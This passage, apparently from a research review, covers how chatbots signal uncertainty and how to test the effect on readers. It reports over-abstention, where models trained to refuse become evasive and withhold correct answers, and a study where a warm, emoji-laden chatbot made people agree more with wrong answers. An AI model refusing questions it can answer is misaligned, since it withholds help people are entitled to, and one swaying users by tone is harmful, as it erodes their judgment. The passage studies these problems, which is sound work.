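The simulation in the 2026 review by Yona and colleagues showed that too much abstention also withholds many correct answers. They estimate that a model would lose less than 5% of its correct answers only if its confidence had an AUC of at least 0.95, which no current method approaches on factual questions. They ask researchers to plot the correct answers lost at every error rate, because a method that appears to reduce errors may only be refusing more often.

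Training a model to abstain using a fixed set of examples may teach it to say "I don't know" about facts it does know, particularly as its knowledge changes during training. According to the same review, a model trained to refuse obscure questions often becomes evasive about familiar subjects too. The abstention row in the table above shows how much information abstaining can lose in long answers, where a refusal discards the good claims with the bad.

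Training a model to give vaguer answers can also make it answer when it should have declined. Ellinger and Groh compared a trained Gemma model with the original on kinds of questions that were not in the training data, ranking right answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers. The original did better in 1,103 cases, and in 916 of these it had said "I don't know" where the trained model gave a wrong answer. They suggest that accepting any value supported by 80% of samples may have encouraged the trained model to answer too readily. Developers should therefore check how many abstentions become wrong answers, as well as how many wrong answers become vaguer right ones.

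## Testing the result on readers

Researchers have tested few of these methods on people, and the human test of LACIE had only five readers. A model can hedge in the right places without helping readers, who may miss the hedges, misread them, or reject too many right answers along with the wrong ones. To find out whether the hedges help, a developer needs an experiment in which people use the answers to make decisions.

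### A test plan

The participants should resemble the system's users in language, expertise and experience with chatbots. The questions should come from real use, and most participants should be unable to answer them unaided. The test then has five steps:

1. Grade the AI's answers to new questions and choose a set in which about half are right, so that there are enough of both kinds to measure.
2. Randomly assign each participant to the old or the new presentation for the whole session. Assign a smaller group to work without AI.
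3. Pay participants for right answers, and let them look things up or say "I don't know".
4. After each question, ask for their final answer, how likely they think the AI's answer is to be correct, and what that answer was.
5. Record the outcomes in the table.

| Outcome | What to record |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | Share of the AI's wrong answers that participants give as their own |
| Right answers rejected | Share of the AI's right answers that participants don't give as their own |
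| Checking | Share of answers that participants look up, counted separately for right and wrong ones |
| Time | Minutes per question, including checking |
| Final accuracy | Shares of participants' answers that are right, wrong and "I don't know" |

Each participant should see one presentation throughout, because people can learn what a hedge means only if hedges consistently match reliability. If the new presentation comes from a retrained model, its answers may also differ in content. The developer should then compare the two systems on all questions, and separately on those where both gave the same answer, which comes closer to isolating the effect of presentation.

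A few hundred participants can be enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of wrong answers that readers accept, the developer needs about 385 judgments of wrong answers per version if the judgments are independent. But one person's judgments tend to be correlated, because some people accept nearly everything. If each participant judges six wrong answers and the correlation between their judgments is 0.2, the test needs twice as many judgments, or about 130 people per version.

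*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) provides a good template. The study gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot was right about half the time. Some people had a neutral chatbot, and others had a warm one that gave the same answers reworded with emojis and friendly phrases. After each question, participants had to identify the option the chatbot had chosen. This check is useful because people in Wu and colleagues' experiment misread the AI's position about one time in ten. A browser extension recorded which web pages participants opened, which is more reliable than asking them afterwards. But most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

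Ratings of trust can't replace these outcomes. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that matches each claim in an answer to evidence in scientific papers and points out unsupported claims. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary citations, but they didn't edit its text significantly more. A developer who measured only trust would have concluded that the interface made the researchers more careful.

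### When one error falls and the other rises

According to the University of Milan-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), people give good advisers too little weight even when they know how good the advisers are, and they lose the most when the advisers are best. Presenting an answer with more doubt could make this worse. Bo, Wan and Anderson found in 2025 that highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers.

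Suppose a test gives these results:

| | Old presentation | New presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 70% | 45% |
| Right answers rejected | 5% | 15% |

In everyday use, the chatbot is right on 800 of every 1,000 questions. With the old presentation, readers would accept 140 wrong answers and reject 40 right ones. With the new one, they would accept 90 and reject 120. Readers would therefore accept 50 fewer wrong answers but reject 80 more right ones, so the old presentation is better if both kinds of error do equal harm.

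If accepting a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the new presentation is better when 50*k* is more than 80, or when *k* is above 1.6. In general, with *a* as the share of the chatbot's answers that are right, it is better when

*k* > [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × (rise in right answers rejected / fall in wrong answers accepted)

For these results, the last fraction is 0.10/0.25, or 0.4.

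| Share of answers that are right | New presentation is better when *k* is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 1.6 |
| 95% | 7.6 |

Someone trying to remember an actor's name loses little by believing a wrong answer, so the old presentation may suit them better. For someone looking up a dose of sotorasib, *k* could easily be above 10, and the new presentation would then be better even with a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. The developer should choose *k* before seeing the results, and may need different values for different subjects.

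The table also shows why an experiment with half the answers wrong makes cautious presentations look too good. The developer can correct for this by applying the two error rates to the chatbot's real accuracy, as above. That assumes readers would treat a more accurate chatbot's answers the same way, so the test is worth repeating with a realistic share of wrong answers. The harm from rejecting a right answer also depends on what the reader does next. A reader who looks it up and finds the chatbot was right loses only a few minutes.

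### What readers make of confidence indicators

A developer can express doubt in the answer's wording or show it in a separate indicator. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) compared the two in an experiment, after interviews and a survey about how people judge AI answers.

In interviews, eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was but disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the interview. This matters because a reader who takes "85% confident" to mean "already checked" has no reason to check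 the answer for errors.

The survey covered 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Nearly all (94.7%) reported checking answers some of the time but not always. They most often looked for more information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources, and least often asked the chatbot how confident it was or compared several chatbots. Most thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health (79%) or legal matters (77%), compared with 42% for role-play and games.

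In the experiment, 5,151 US adults each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It had no indicator or one of five:

- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
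- source icons, with confident or doubtful wording in the answer

Participants rated the answer and their trust in the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

Participants rated how accurate answers seemed on a five-point scale. Answers presented with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those with low confidence 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so participants could barely tell them apart. Trust was slightly higher with labels than with percentages, but once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect, while correctness had a large one (1.9 standard deviations).

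Once readers know whether an answer is right, an estimate of whether it is right adds nothing, so the disappearance of the effect isn't evidence that indicators are useless. The comparison between types of indicator is also less informative than it seems, because it averages the high- and low-confidence versions. An indicator that greatly raised trust in some answers and greatly lowered it in others could have the same average as one that did nothing. Comparing the gap between high and low confidence is more useful. For perceived accuracy, that gap didn't differ significantly among the four indicators that expressed confidence.

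The gap was small for all of them, but the experiment gave people little reason to pay attention. They saw a single screenshot and had nothing to decide. The researchers also assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so the indicators weren't reliable. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators had less effect on medical answers, which people trusted less in general, but their analyses found no significant difference between topics in the effect of high or low confidence.

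### Choosing between wording and an indicator

On this evidence, wording that expresses doubt and a separate indicator affect readers about equally, although Warren and colleagues always combined the wording with source icons. Other differences may matter more in practice. Wording stays with the answer when someone copies it into an email, and a reader can't easily skip it. An indicator can be more precise, and a developer can correct it without retraining the model.

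*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people may trust a precise number too much even if it is well calibrated on average. How certain an AI appears can also affect people's confidence in their decisions more than whether its advice is right. In one experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about 0.25 points more confident, on a seven-point scale, when the AI showed high rather than low certainty, but only about 0.14 points more confident when its advice was right rather than wrong.

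A reliability indicator should include an explanation of its number, such as "Answers like this are right about 70% of the time." To choose between an indicator and doubtful wording, a developer can add three groups of readers to the test, one shown doubtful wording, one shown an indicator and one shown both. All three should get the same estimate of reliability. Otherwise, one design could do better only because its estimate was more accurate.

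### Highlighting the doubtful parts

A highlight can show which part of a long answer needs checking. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Do and colleagues in which answers were easier to check, and trust was higher, when phrases were marked by how factual they were. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which programmers finished sooner when the system highlighted the code they were most likely to have to edit. But in trials that Martin-Boyle and colleagues summarise, marking uncertain words often slowed people down and didn't reliably improve their decisions about when to rely on the AI.

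Part of the difficulty is that a highlight doesn't explain what might be wrong. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that marks doubtful words, sentences and passages, as well as statements that seem to contradict each other. The system ranks them by how much they need checking, explains each doubt and suggests what to do, such as searching the web. The researchers compared it with a simpler interface that used the same method to estimate support for the text, but labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

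Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 each used both interfaces to prepare an AI-written text for a teammate. They could check only five items per text.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on items without errors | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Correct judgments about checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of notes for the teammate (out of 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

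All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgments. U-Lens helped people find errors in less time, but the study was too small to show whether it also helped them judge those items correctly. Participants also found the task less demanding with U-Lens, although eight thought the explanations were too long or repetitive.

The main danger is that readers will miss errors in the text that U-Lens leaves unmarked. Six participants worried that following the marks broke up their reading or narrowed their attention, and one admitted to not reading the unmarked parts carefully. Another would never have checked an unmarked sentence that contained an error. The same could happen with hedges, since a reader who learns that doubtful claims have a "probably" may stop questioning the rest. A test should therefore count the errors that readers accept in passages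 without a warning, because an increase there could cancel out the benefit of the warnings.

### What people check when they are free to

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a button under each chatbot answer opened a web search, but 63 of the 199 participants never visited an ordinary website. Another 82 visited at least one for each of the six questions. Whether people visited a website depended much more on the person than on the question. People who trusted chatbots checked less, and people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot visited more websites.

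Participants were no more likely to check the chatbot's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. That is unsurprising, because the researchers had made the right and wrong answers similar in structure. Developers should aim for a presentation that leads people to check wrong answers in particular, since an increase in checking overall could just mean that they are looking up more right ones.

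Checking also didn't guarantee a right answer. People who visited more websites were no more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict or are easy to misread. People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate, but the same person did no better on questions where they consulted more of these tools, so the advantage may come from differences between the people rather than from using the tools.

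The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer. The estimated effect on right answers was almost as large, though it narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Warmth therefore probably makes people agree more in general, although the researchers present the effect as a danger that arises when the chatbot is wrong. Very few participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they had decided, so asking readers what influenced them would not have revealed its effect.

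*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined how often people question a chatbot's answers when no researcher is watching. It analysed 489,283 answers from real conversations, along with the user's next message. In the 368,644 cases where the user was responding to something that could be checked, users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, 28.7% of the time. Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five such cases, the rate was above 70% in the most sceptical tenth.

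After an answer with uncertain wording, the ratio of checking to accepting was only about 10% higher, and the ratio of disputing to accepting only about 4% higher. But in the 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people searched the web noticeably more often when an answer had a first-person hedge. The two results may be compatible, because Biswas and Lin could see only what people wrote to the chatbot, not what they looked up elsewhere. Users may also have learned that chatbots' hedges are not very informative.

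About 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or another authority, while only 1.3% contained a web address that readers could open. The method for detecting references to authority was right only about two thirds of the time in a small audit, and the saved conversations may lack some links that users saw. Even so, a developer who measures whether readers check answers has to make sure they can check them.

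### Losing the option of "I don't know"

Presentation can also affect whether people answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI said "I don't know" 44% of the time, while those who could ask it did so 3% of the time. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that accuracy fell from 27% to 9%.

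The separate experiments gave similar results. In one that measured confidence, accuracy fell from 28% to 10% while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Even when the advice appeared automatically, without people asking for it, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

Financial stakes made participants somewhat more careful. When they earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17%. In a later experiment that reminded participants of the stakes before every question, the share of "I don't know" answers with AI rose from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% without AI.

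The fall in accuracy was largely to be expected, because the advice was nearly always wrong. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more informative, but participants weren't necessarily irrational to give fewer of them. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly relying on a dependable tool, since the tool was unreliable. But participants didn't know that, and the newer models the researchers tried often answered most of the questions correctly. Someone used to such models had some reason to accept the advice.

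The experiments give developers a reason to let test participants decline to answer. A test that forces a choice can't detect when a presentation turns an honest "I don't know" into a confident mistake. Repeating the film questions with advice hedged to match its reliability would also be worthwhile. The experiments mainly compared advice with no advice, so they don't show whether hedging would have led more participants to say "I don't know".

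### What a short experiment misses

Readers need time to learn what a chatbot's hedges mean. Suppose its unhedged answers are right 90% of the time and its hedged ones 60%. To detect that difference dependably, a reader would need to learn whether about 29 answers of each kind were right. A reader who asks ten questions a day, gets two hedged answers and later learns the truth about one answer in ten would need nearly five months. Many readers will never get that much feedback, so it may help to tell them how often hedged answers are right. A trial of several weeks could show whether they use that information and whether they stop noticing the hedges.

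Rare errors are harder still to test. Suppose an old chatbot always sounds confident and is wrong 10% of the time. If readers check 40% of its answers and catch every error in those, 6% of its answers mislead them. A new chatbot's confident answers are wrong only 2% of the time, so readers learn to trust them and check just 5%. Now 1.9% of these answers mislead readers, but readers miss 95% of the errors, up from 60%. If those errors are concentrated where mistakes are dangerous, such as a dose that the model always gets wrong, the harm could outweigh the benefit of misleading readers less often.

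A participant who saw 40 such answers would on average meet fewer than one error. The developer can therefore plant some confidently stated errors late in a longer trial, on harmless subjects, and tell participants afterwards. The change in trust when participants discover these errors is also worth measuring. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, average trust rose by 0.45 points when an answer proved right and fell by 1.42 when it proved wrong. Trust fell more overall after high-confidence answers, though perhaps partly because trust in them had started higher.

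*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible chatbot answers. Of the chatbot users, 49% said such errors had not changed their trust, and 31% said the errors had significantly reduced it.

Some participants in Ryser and colleagues' study trusted answers less when the stakes were higher. One trusted answers completely when an error wouldn't matter, but only "70-80%" when the information had to be correct. A test with trivia may therefore be a poor guide to how people treat medical advice. Hedges also need separate tests in each language, because a translated phrase may express more or less doubt than the original.

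When the chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment was wrong, people who felt familiar with the topic were less likely to get the right answer, while people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to. An average over all readers could therefore hide that a presentation helps one group and misleads the other. Even a thorough test eventually goes out of date, because updating the model can change its accuracy and calibration.

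### When the work is done

A developer can reasonably call the work done when tests with people meet these conditions:

1. At the chatbot's real accuracy, and with the value of *k* chosen in advance, the two kinds of error together do less harm than with the old presentation, by more than chance would explain.
2. Readers' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than before and is at least as well calibrated.
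3. The answers are as accurate and useful as before, and people who use them do better than people without AI.
4. Readers check wrong answers more often than right ones, and they don't accept more of the errors that have no warning.
5. These results hold in every language the chatbot supports, for novices and experts, and for high-stakes questions.
6. They still hold after several weeks of ordinary use, including for planted errors that sound assured.
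7. The developer has a plan to repeat the tests whenever the model, the reliability estimate or the interface changes.
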